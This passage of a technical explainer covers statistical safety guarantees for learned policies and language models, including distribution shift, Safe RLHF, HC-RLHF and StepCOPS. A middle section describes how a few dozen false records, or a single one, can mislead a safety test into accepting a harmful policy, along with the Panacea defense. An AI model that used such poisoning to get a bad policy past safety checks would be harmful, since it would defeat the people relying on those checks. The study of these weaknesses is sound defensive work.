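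The first tests used three data sets where a model chooses which examples to learn from, some of them forbidden. The method kept the share of forbidden choices at the 20% target, and in some cases the model learned better than it did without the limit. In a second test, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that resembles protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals broke the problem's rules. Limiting that share to somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The violations in these tests were invalid proposals or breaches of artificial constraints, so the results show that the method can control the rate of violations, but not that it prevents serious harm.

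Conformal policy control can fall back on the safe policy by making β small enough, but the user has to know beforehand that this policy's expected harm is within the tolerance. A Seldonian algorithm can start without any acceptable policy and return No Solution Found.

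## Does the guarantee survive changed or corrupted data?

A safety test measures harm on held-out data. Its result holds in later use only if later cases come from the same distribution and the records are accurate. Either condition can fail, because a hospital's patients change over the years, and people and devices make recording errors.

### A program that passes on one mix of patients and fails on another

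The fracture program missed 35 of 500 held-out fractures, or 7%, and passed the t-test for a limit of 10%. Suppose 400 of those fractures were in adults, of which it missed 12 (3%), and 100 were in children, of which it missed 23 (23%). If a second hospital uses the program and half of its fractures are in children, the expected miss rate is

0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 23% = 13%

The program performs as well on each group as before, but it now breaks the limit. If the observed rates are the true ones, this happens whenever children account for more than 35% of fractures. More test data from the first hospital would not reveal the problem, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the 7%.

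Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, sort such changes by what stays the same.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Shares of the groups | People within each group | More patients are children |
| Covariate | People's features | The outcome for given features | Incomes fall, but people with a given income repay as often as before |
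| Label | How common an outcome is | The features of people with that outcome | A disease spreads, with the same symptoms |
| Concept | The link between features and outcome | Often the features themselves | A new drug changes how an illness develops |

Most real shifts combine several of these. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) shows that a classifier trained on a state's 2014 US census data could become less accurate and less fair when reused to predict incomes in 2018.

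### Testing against the worst expected mix

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, extended the Seldonian approach to populations whose group shares change. With their method, Shifty, the user states the new share of each group, or an interval for each share. The algorithm needs no data from the new population, because it reweights the old data, much as importance sampling does for policies:

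weight = group's share of fractures in the new population / its share in the held-out data

If children will account for half the fractures, each child's record gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each adult's gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The estimated miss rate is (23 × 2.5 + 12 × 0.625)/500 = 13%, as before. If a hospital knows only what share of all its patients will be children, the algorithm calculates their share of fractures from how often each group had fractures in the old data.

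When the user gives intervals, the safety test computes the upper bound for every mix within them and uses the largest. In the fracture example, the mix with the most children gives the largest bound.

| Largest expected share of children | Estimated miss rate | Upper bound (t-test) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 7.0% | 8.9% | Candidate returned |
| 24% | 7.8% | 9.9% | Candidate returned |
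| 30% | 9.0% | 11.5% | No Solution Found |
| 50% | 13.0% | 16.9% | No Solution Found |

At 30%, the estimate is still below the limit, but the upper bound is above it. The larger weights also widen the margin to 2.5 percentage points, from 1.9 with no change. The hospital does not have to divide δ among the possible mixes, because only one of them will occur and the largest bound is at least as high as the bound for that one.

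Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the 1994 US census and on the Brazilian student records. The census models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and had to treat black and white people alike after the share of one sex fell from 32% to 15%. The student models had to treat women and men alike after one racial group grew from 0.6% of students to 30%.

When the new shares were known, Shifty stayed within the allowed failure rate of 5% under all five fairness definitions. Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn, a method for learning from unrepresentative samples, often returned unfair models, although Fairlearn was consistently fair under equal opportunity on the census data. On the student data, the limits for equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive equality were strict. Under these three definitions, Shifty tended to return No Solution Found, and all the other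 methods exceeded the 5% failure rate.

In *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023) repeated the Shifty experiments for both known and unknown shares. Their results supported the fairness guarantee, but they could not confirm that Shifty loses no accuracy when it has enough data. They found the comparison difficult because Shifty and its competitors used different kinds of classifiers and search methods. Shifty's published code uses a search method that needs more time, computing power and data than the usual gradient-based training.

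In these experiments, the researchers created the shifts by resampling the same records, so the people within each group stayed the same. A real hospital with more children might also have younger children or a different X-ray machine. Shifty's guarantee does not cover such changes, or group shares that fall outside the user's intervals. A newer method by Taturyan and colleagues also gives fairness guarantees over a range of group mixes without requiring the user to know which mix will occur.

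A simpler remedy is to limit the miss rate for children and for adults separately, since neither rate depends on the mix of children and adults. The program above would exceed the limit for children in both hospitals. As with rare skin cancers, the difficulty is finding enough cases in each group.

### When an outcome becomes more common in one group

In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study a kind of label shift in which the frequency of an outcome changes more in one group than in another. Within each group, the features of people with that outcome keep the same distribution. They prove that some fairness definitions still hold after this shift and that others generally do not.

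Suppose a program flags 80% of people who have a disease and 20% of people who don't, in both groups. If a share p of a group has the disease, the program flags

p × 80% + (1 − p) × 20%

of the group. In the table, the disease spreads in group B only.

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Flagged, among people with the disease | 80% | 80% | 80% |
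| Flagged, among people without it | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged, among everyone | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| Have the disease, among people flagged | 63% | 63% | 80% |

The program still satisfies equalized odds, because the second and third rows have not changed. It no longer satisfies demographic parity, because it now flags 12 percentage points more of group B. It also loses predictive parity, which requires a flag to be equally reliable in both groups.

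Asiaee and Aryan show that a classifier that does better than chance in both groups can satisfy demographic parity before and after the change only if the share of people it flags happens to change by the same amount in each group. The choice of g therefore also affects how long a test result stays valid. A hospital that limits differences in error rates can keep relying on its test result when disease rates change, but one that limits differences in flagging rates has to test again.

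The hospital can do this without waiting for new diagnoses. If the program now flags 50% of group B, solving the formula for p gives (50 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 50%. Asiaee and Aryan's algorithm estimates new disease rates from unlabeled data in this way, then adjusts each group's cutoff to restore demographic parity. But if the new cases are milder and harder to detect, the 80% changes too, and even equalized odds can fail.

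### Forecasting a policy's performance

Policies can also go out of date. For example, an insulin dosing policy that worked well for a diabetes patient last year may work badly now, because sensitivity to insulin changes over time. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues adapted the Seldonian safety test to such problems in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), with an algorithm called SPIN. They define safety as doing no worse than the baseline policy in a future episode.

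Suppose a new policy would have earned returns of 10, 9, 8 and 7 in the past four months, while the baseline would have earned 7 each month. The new policy has the better average, 8.5 against 7, so a test that assumes nothing changes would favor it. But if its decline continues, it will earn 6 next month, less than the baseline.

SPIN looks at the trend:

1. Use importance sampling to estimate what each policy would have earned in every past episode.
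2. Fit a curve to each policy's estimates and extend it to the future episode.
3. Measure the uncertainty of each forecast by flipping the signs of the curve's errors at random, refitting the curve, and repeating this many times.
4. Accept the new policy if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the baseline's. Each bound gets half of the failure probability.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommendation system whose users' interests change with the seasons. The table shows how often each method broke the safety requirement when the target was 5%.

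| Speed of change | SPIN | Safety test that assumes no change | Forecast without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The test that assumes no change failed most often when change was slow. Faster change makes the estimates vary more, which widens the bounds, so the algorithm keeps the baseline more often. With slow change, the bounds are narrow enough for the algorithm to accept a policy whose advantage is disappearing. SPIN improved on the baseline more than this test did whenever the environment changed, but less when it did not. SPIN's failure rate stayed near 5% in a diabetes simulator, even though performance there did not exactly follow the kind of curve SPIN assumes.

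SPIN needs performance to change smoothly, because no algorithm can forecast arbitrary changes. Its guarantee does not cover sudden changes, such as damage to a robot, or changes that the policy causes, as when borrowers alter their applications to suit a bank's new rules. The confidence level is exact only in the limit of unlimited data, so failure rates can be slightly above 5%.

A common alternative is to give recent data more weight. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025), the resulting estimates are significantly biased when used to predict performance in the distant future.

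### How few false records can mislead a test

Even if the environment stays the same, the records may be wrong. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) mention an earlier study of sepsis treatment that relied on doctors' handwritten notes. To allow for the worst errors, Ozisik and Thomas assumed that an attacker adds false records to the data used for the safety test. A test that can withstand this attack can also withstand the same number of accidental errors.

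They measure a test's security by a number α, which bounds how much a given number of false records can raise the test's lower bound on a policy's return. A smaller α means a more secure test. Returns in their analysis run from 0 to 1, so an α of 1 or more offers no useful protection, because the worst possible policy could appear to be the best. They found that α is usually at least 1 for the standard tests.

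The problem comes largely from importance weights, since a single record with a huge weight can dominate the average. A test of an ordinary classifier doesn't use these weights, so adding one false record to the 500 fractures would change the observed miss rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Ozisik and Thomas studied two tests in a small grid world and a diabetes simulator, giving each test 1,500 genuine records and a policy that was worse than the baseline. With ordinary importance sampling, 49 false records, about 3% of the total, were enough for the test to accept the bad policy. With a variant that divides the weights by their sum, one false record was enough. The variant is usually more accurate, so its estimate starts closer to the true return and has to rise less to exceed the baseline's. The researchers note that an incorrectly set insulin pump could produce 49 bad records in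 a morning.

The Panacea algorithm caps the importance weights. The user chooses an acceptable α and states the largest number of records that might be false, and the algorithm computes the cap. For ordinary importance sampling with 1,500 records, α = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula gives a cap of about 148 if at most one record is false, and about 3.1 if up to 49 are. A low cap reduces the estimated returns of good policies, so the algorithm keeps the baseline more often.

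With α = 0.1 and ordinary importance sampling, Panacea did not accept the bad policy in either problem, even with 150 false records. With the variant and α = 0.01, it took 65 false records to mislead the test in the diabetes simulator, and no number the researchers tried was enough in the grid world. The choice of α matters a great deal, since at α = 1 one false record was again enough in the diabetes simulator.

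NeurIPS published both the paper and its reviews (2020). One reviewer doubted that users could know how many of their records were false, as Panacea requires. Another pointed out that the worst case may be far worse than realistic errors, which makes it hard to judge whether the protection is worth its drawbacks. A third objected that the analysis leaves out methods without a safety test, such as SPIBB, and guessed that false records would mislead those too. The paper's results show that the tests can be fragile, but not how often ordinary errors lead to a harmful policy.

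### Testing until something passes

A guarantee can also fail when the data are accurate and nothing has changed. Suppose a hospital tests a candidate, gets No Solution Found, adjusts the model and tests again. If it tests 20 unsafe candidates independently at δ = 0.05, the probability that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. Each test still meets its 5% limit, but the hospital keeps only the model that passes. Reusing the same held-out data can make the problem worse, because the hospital may learn from each failure which changes suit those particular X-rays.

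The hospital can correct for repeated testing by dividing δ by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each is allowed a 0.25% risk, and the total risk stays at or below 5%. To pass the exact binomial test, the program could then miss at most 31 of the 500 fractures instead of 38, so the candidate with 35 misses would fail. This correction works on a single data set if the hospital lists its candidates in advance. It also works if the hospital learns only that each rejected candidate failed, and stops at the first one that passes. If developers see the scores or the missed X-rays, they can tailor the next model to them, and dividing δ by 20 is no longer enough.

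The other remedy is to use fresh data for each test, which prevents this tailoring. Twenty tests would then require 10,000 fractures instead of 500. The risk still adds up over the tests, so the hospital also has to divide δ among them to keep the total at 5%.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that each of SPIN's tests should ideally use new data, but they reuse old data because doing so makes the bounds much tighter. In their experiments, the error from reuse was small compared with the error from ignoring change. This supports reuse in their setting, where SPIN's failure rate stayed close to the target, but the guarantee still does not cover reused data.

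### Do fixed definitions last longer?

A shield's guarantee can survive some changes that would invalidate a Seldonian test. The water tank's shield does not depend on how likely each flow is, so its guarantee holds even if high flows become ten times as common. A Seldonian limit on how often the tank runs low could fail after the same change. But the shield's guarantee no longer holds when a flow falls outside the modeled range, such as after a pipe bursts.

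When the model's margins come from data, changing the policy can be enough to make them out of date. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (a 2026 paper) deals with controllers that improve in rounds. A margin calibrated in one round is valid only for the policy that produced the data, because a new policy takes the machine into different situations. The method therefore requires

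new margin ≥ old margin + largest error that the change of policy can add

If the old margin is 0.10 m and the new policy can add 0.04 m of error, the controller needs a margin of 0.14 m. Small policy updates keep the extra margin small, but calculating it requires knowing how strongly the policy affects the error.

Safe policy improvement depends on data about the baseline policy's past performance, which can also go out of date. In SPIN's experiments, the baseline was nearly optimal at the start but became unsuitable as the environment changed. SPIN therefore forecasts the baseline's return as well as the new policy's. Even with a correct forecast, if a patient's condition changes and both policies cause more low blood sugar, the new policy can still count as safe because it is compared only with the baseline.

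Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated patients across three types of diabetes and three age groups. Policies that met their safety limits in training often broke them with new patients. The researchers then added a shield that used a learned model of glucose to block unsafe doses. For two strong algorithms, this increased the time patients spent in the target glucose range by 13–14% and reduced a measure of clinical risk. The shield helps because it checks each dose for the current patient, whereas the training limits applied to earlier patients. But its predictions also come from data, so it could still allow an unsafe dose for a patient whose body responds in a way the model has not learned.

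## Language models: learned costs, safety tests and who writes the rules

No instrument measures how harmful a chatbot's answer is, whereas a patient can check a shield's predictions with a glucose meter. Researchers who want to limit the harm from chatbots train a cost model on human judgments and use its scores instead of measuring harm directly, so their limits and guarantees apply to the scores.

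A language model is a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. Developers first train it to predict text and then fine-tune it on good example answers. The next stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score responses so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

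If A leads by 1 point, people should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3 points, they should prefer it 95% of the time. The algorithm then adjusts the language model to raise its average reward. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, because models trained only to raise the reward tend to give worse answers.

### Safe RLHF puts a limit on average cost

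If someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. An annotator asked only which response is better has to weigh helpfulness against harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark each response as safe or harmful, using 14 categories such as violence, privacy violations and misinformation, and then rank responses separately by helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

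A reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels set zero as the boundary between safe and harmful responses. A cost of 3 means there is about a 95% chance that annotators would call the response harmful, and a cost of −3 means about 5%.

Ideally, no response would have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues found this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. A limit on an average allows safe responses to offset a harmful one. For example, nine costs of −5 and one of 15 average −3.

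To enforce the limit, the algorithm maximizes

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

and keeps adjusting λ, which is called a Lagrange multiplier:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

The step size α was 0.04 in the last round, where λ started at 1. The table shows three updates with invented average costs.

| Average cost | Amount above the limit of −3 | Old λ | New λ |
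|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| −5 | −2 | 1.35 | 1.21 |

λ works like a price on harm. Suppose one response has a reward of 6 and a cost of 4, and another has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1. At λ = 1 both are worth 2. At λ = 1.35 the first is worth 0.60 and the second 1.65, so training favors the less harmful one.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave harmful responses to 53% of their evaluation prompts. Three rounds of training reduced the share to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. They compared the method with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Even the best of these, 1 and 2, improved helpfulness and harmlessness less than the method did, according to GPT-4. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the same attack sessions that supplied training prompts, so new kinds of attack might succeed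 more often. The study also did not cover conversations longer than a single response.

Researchers have since varied the scheme. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the alternating updates to models that also take images, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model generates its response. Conformal policy control can also limit a model's behavior without retraining it, but it needs a safe model to start from.

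### What convergence results promise

Safe RLHF belongs to a family of problems called constrained Markov decision processes. These add one or more cost functions, each with a threshold, to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The task is to

maximize the expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ threshold for each cost function

At its optimal value, the multiplier λ is the rate at which the return would rise if the limit were relaxed. If λ is 2, relaxing the limit by a small amount would raise the return by about twice that amount.

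In an earlier example, no λ gave the smallest cos(x) with sin(x) at or below 0.5. A constrained Markov decision process avoids this difficulty because its policies can choose actions at random. Choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half gives an average of 0.5 for both sin(x) and cos(x), and this average cos(x) is lower than the 0.87 of the best single x. But if an algorithm moves λ back and forth around its correct value of 1, the policy jumps between x = 0 and x = π/2. The average over training can then meet the limit while the final policy has a sin(x) of 1, twice the limit.

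Many convergence proofs cover only this average. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, object that developers deploy the last model, not the average of all the models produced during training. A simplified version of their example has two numbers, x and y, whose correct values are both zero. At each step, x increases by 0.1 × y and y decreases by 0.1 × x. The pair circles the solution, and its distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step, or 64% over 100 steps.

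They dampen the circling by predicting the next policy and the next multiplier and using the predictions in the actual update. They prove that the last policy converges to the best one if training can choose any probabilities for the responses. For a neural network, which can't represent every choice, they prove only that the last policy ends up near the best one. The distance depends on estimation errors and the network's limitations. The proofs also assume that some policy stays strictly within every limit.

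Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat a conversation as a process that can continue indefinitely, and they use human judgments directly instead of training reward and cost models. For one of their two algorithms, the average shortfall in reward and the average violation of the limit are both at most proportional to

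1/√T + L√(ln M / M) + γ^H / (1 − γ)

T is the number of updates, M the number of people who judge each comparison, H the length of the conversations they see, and γ the discount factor. L depends on how people's choices reflect differences in quality. With γ = 0.9 and H = 80, the last term is only 0.002. Raising M from 16 to 256 cuts the middle term by about two thirds.

This algorithm needs comparisons for every action in every state, which is impossible for a language model because the number of possible conversations is enormous. The second algorithm does not need them all, but it converges more slowly. The researchers tested both on a simulated problem with ten states and four actions, using simulated judges.

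These results show that training can approach a good solution to the problem as stated, but they do not give the probability that a particular trained model exceeds its limit on new prompts.

### HC-RLHF adds a safety test

HC-RLHF, the method that Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, gives such a probability. The user chooses a limit τ on average cost and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then works as follows:

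1. Train a reward model and a cost model on separate human judgments.
2. Set aside some prompts for the safety test.
3. Train the language model on the remaining prompts with a deliberately pessimistic limit, adjusting λ as in Safe RLHF.
4. Let the trained model answer the held-out prompts, and score its answers with the cost model.
5. Compute a t-test upper bound on the average cost. Return the model if the bound is at or below τ, and otherwise return No Solution Found.

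The pessimistic limit in step 3 is

average cost + K × s ≤ τ, where K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, B the number of responses in a training batch, and m the number of held-out prompts. The t values come from the same table as in the safety test. The researchers picked the factors 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well.

In the experiments, m was 4,000 and δ was 10%. If B is 128 and s is 5, K is about 0.5, so with τ = 0 the training target is an average cost of −2.5 or lower. Most of the safety margin therefore comes from training, since the safety test adds only 0.1 and a model with an average cost of −0.1 could pass it.

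Penalizing the standard deviation discourages responses that are far more harmful than average, but as a side effect it also discourages responses that are far less harmful. If the average cost is −2, responses with costs of 8 and −12 get the same extra penalty, although the ordinary penalty for cost still favors the one with −12.

Testing a chatbot is easier than testing an insulin policy because developers can run the new model on the held-out prompts without putting anyone at risk, so they don't need importance sampling. If a cost model's scores span a known range of 40 points, even Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of only 0.7 points with 4,000 prompts.

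### How well HC-RLHF worked

The researchers used HC-RLHF to train three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, on a public data set of helpfulness and harmfulness judgments. They compared the results with those of Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for both methods. HC-RLHF produced fewer harmful responses, as scored by the cost model. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini compare answers to 100 unseen prompts.

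| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The harmlessness results are suggestive but not conclusive. If the two Llama models were equally harmless, one would still lead by 46 to 29 or more about 6% of the time. The figure for Qwen2.5-3B is about 10%. The comparison also does not show what the safety test adds, because HC-RLHF was trained with a target well below the limit, while Safe RLHF was trained with the limit itself. Safe RLHF might have done as well with a lower limit.

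The same difficulty affects an experiment with five limits. The researchers trained Llama3.2-3B once for each combination of method and limit, then checked on a large held-out data set whether each model met its limit.

| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Broken | Broken |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

A method that aims at the limit itself will sometimes slightly exceed it, and even a small excess appears in the table as a failure. The researchers acknowledge that one trial per limit is too few to establish a failure rate.

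They measured the failure rate of HC-RLHF separately, with Qwen2-1.5B, τ = 0 and δ = 10%. They drew 30 training sets of 1,000 prompts each and trained a model on each set. All 30 models passed the safety test, and none broke the limit on a large held-out data set. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

This is barely below the permitted 10%, and 28 clean trials would not have been enough. The researchers also resampled all the training sets from the same pool of data, so the trials were not fully independent. The safety test never rejected a model, so the result would have been the same without it. The experiment therefore supports the pessimistic training but doesn't show that the test catches bad models.

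The limit may also have been easy to meet. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so this objective does not set zero as the border between safe and harmful. In later work with a cost model trained only on comparisons, the reference model's average cost was close to zero. If that was also true here, τ = 0 required only that a model be about as harmless on average as the reference model, which had not yet been trained to reduce harm.

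### What the guarantee leaves out

The HC-RLHF guarantee applies to the average score from one cost model. Cost models make mistakes; for example, the one from the last round of Safe RLHF agreed with the annotators' safety labels 86% of the time. Training also pushes a language model toward responses that the cost model rates as harmless, even when that rating is wrong. The safety test uses new prompts but the same cost model, so it repeats these mistakes.

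The t-test assumes that average costs are normally distributed, which makes HC-RLHF quasi-Seldonian in the terms of Thomas and colleagues. With 4,000 prompts, this assumption is usually a small problem unless rare responses have extremely high costs. The guarantee also assumes that people will send the same mix of prompts after release as in the test. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and leave such distribution shift to future work.

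If HC-RLHF returns No Solution Found, the developer may fall back on the reference model. That model may be far from safe, since a cost model in the later work rated 45% of a reference model's responses as harmful.

### Limiting the worst responses

That later work, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison of the whole distribution of costs. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model and the reference model from lowest to highest and compares them at each percentile. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher at any percentile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. In training, RAD requires an average reduction in cost of at least κ across the percentiles, counting any percentile where the new model is worse as zero. The experiments used κ = 10.

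| Responses | Reference cost | New cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least harmful quarter | −6 | −24 | 18 |
| Next quarter | −2 | −18 | 16 |
| Next quarter | 2 | −4 | 6 |
| Most harmful quarter | 6 | 8 | 0 |

In this invented example the average gain is 10, so the new model meets the requirement even though its most harmful responses have become worse. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues expect such reversals to shrink toward zero as training continues. RAD also lets the user give more weight to the highest costs. If the user put all the weight on the most harmful quarter, the gain would be zero and the new model would fail.

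They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven weightings. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 92% for RAD with equal weights and 97% for RAD with all the weight on the highest costs. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o mini rated the version of RAD weighted toward the highest costs above Safe RLHF in 29% of cases and below it in 25%, with the rest tied. These differences are small, and some results varied by ten points or more between training runs. RAD has no held-out test, so it does not bound the probability of returning a model whose highest costs are too high.

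Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, do test the tail, but they choose among finished systems instead of training a new one. Each candidate combines a trained model with a system prompt and settings for generating text. A jury of five language models scores its responses from 0 to 100, and a higher score is better. The method looks for a floor that at most 10% of a candidate's scores fall below:

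1. Score each candidate on 4,000 prompts, and propose as its floor the score that 7.5% of its responses fall below.
2. Score each candidate on 2,500 new prompts, and count the scores below its floor.
3. Use an exact binomial test to decide whether the true share below the floor is less than 10%.
4. Return the candidate with the highest floor that passes, or none if no certified floor reaches a minimum set in advance.

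Holm's method tests the candidate with the strongest evidence at δ/24, the next at δ/23, and so on until one fails. This keeps the total failure probability at or below δ but certifies more floors than testing every candidate at δ/24. Suppose there are 24 candidates, δ = 5%, and one candidate's proposed floor is 60. If 190 of its 2,500 new scores are below 60, the floor passes even the strictest test, which allows about 207 scores below the floor.

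In 500 trials with 24 candidates, the selected system's floor was valid 96.4% of the time, and the method returned nothing in 2.4% of trials. Shihab and colleagues stress that the guarantee covers the jury's scores, not human safety. Limiting the worst 10% also gives little assurance against a disaster that happens once in 10,000 responses. A language model can easily generate the roughly 30,000 responses needed to certify a limit that low, but a person or another model has to judge them reliably.

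### Rules from the developer and rules from the deployer

The user of HC-RLHF chooses τ and δ, but the definition of harm is built into the cost model. In Safe RLHF, that definition came from the 14 categories the annotators applied, one of which was controversial topics and politics. A company building a political history tutor might not want to treat such topics as harmful. To change the definition, it would have to collect new judgments, train a new cost model and retrain the tutor.

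Many developers describe the behavior they want from their models in ordinary language. OpenAI revised its description on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version rests on five values: models should follow what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and show care for those affected. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Application developers give instructions within those boundaries, and users within what the developers allow. A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions.

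Written values can guide a model in unforeseen situations and cover harms that are hard to express as a formula. But a description of intended behavior does not show how often a model follows it. OpenAI said that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

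The organization that deploys a model can also write its own policy and supply it at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in 2025, take a written policy and a piece of content as input and classify whether the content violates the policy. Controllable safety alignment, which Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a chatbot to follow a description of acceptable behavior that the deployer puts in the chatbot's prompt. In both cases, the deployer can change the rules by editing text, without retraining the model.

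| Approach | Who defines harm | How to change the definition | Statistical guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Researchers and annotators | New judgments, a new cost model and retraining | None |
| HC-RLHF | Researchers and annotators | The same, plus a new safety test | On the average cost score |
| StepCOPS | Whoever sets up the jury | A new jury and new tests | On the lowest 10% of jury scores |
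| Model Spec | OpenAI, with instructions from others inside its boundaries | A new text and further training | None |
| Policy supplied at run time | Deployer | A new text | None |

A deployer can add a guarantee by testing the model against the written policy. Suppose a pharmacy forbids its chatbot from recommending a dose without asking about other medicines, and wants violations in at most 2% of responses. It runs the chatbot on 1,000 held-out prompts, and a classifier given the policy flags 12 responses. The exact binomial upper bound on the violation rate, with δ = 5%, is about 1.9%, so the chatbot passes.

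However, the bound applies only to flagged responses. If the classifier catches only 80% of violations and raises no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 1.9%/0.8, or about 2.4%. The pharmacy would have to lower its limit on flagged responses to 1.6%, and the chatbot would then fail. The pharmacy also needs enough real violations labeled by people to know that the classifier catches 80%.
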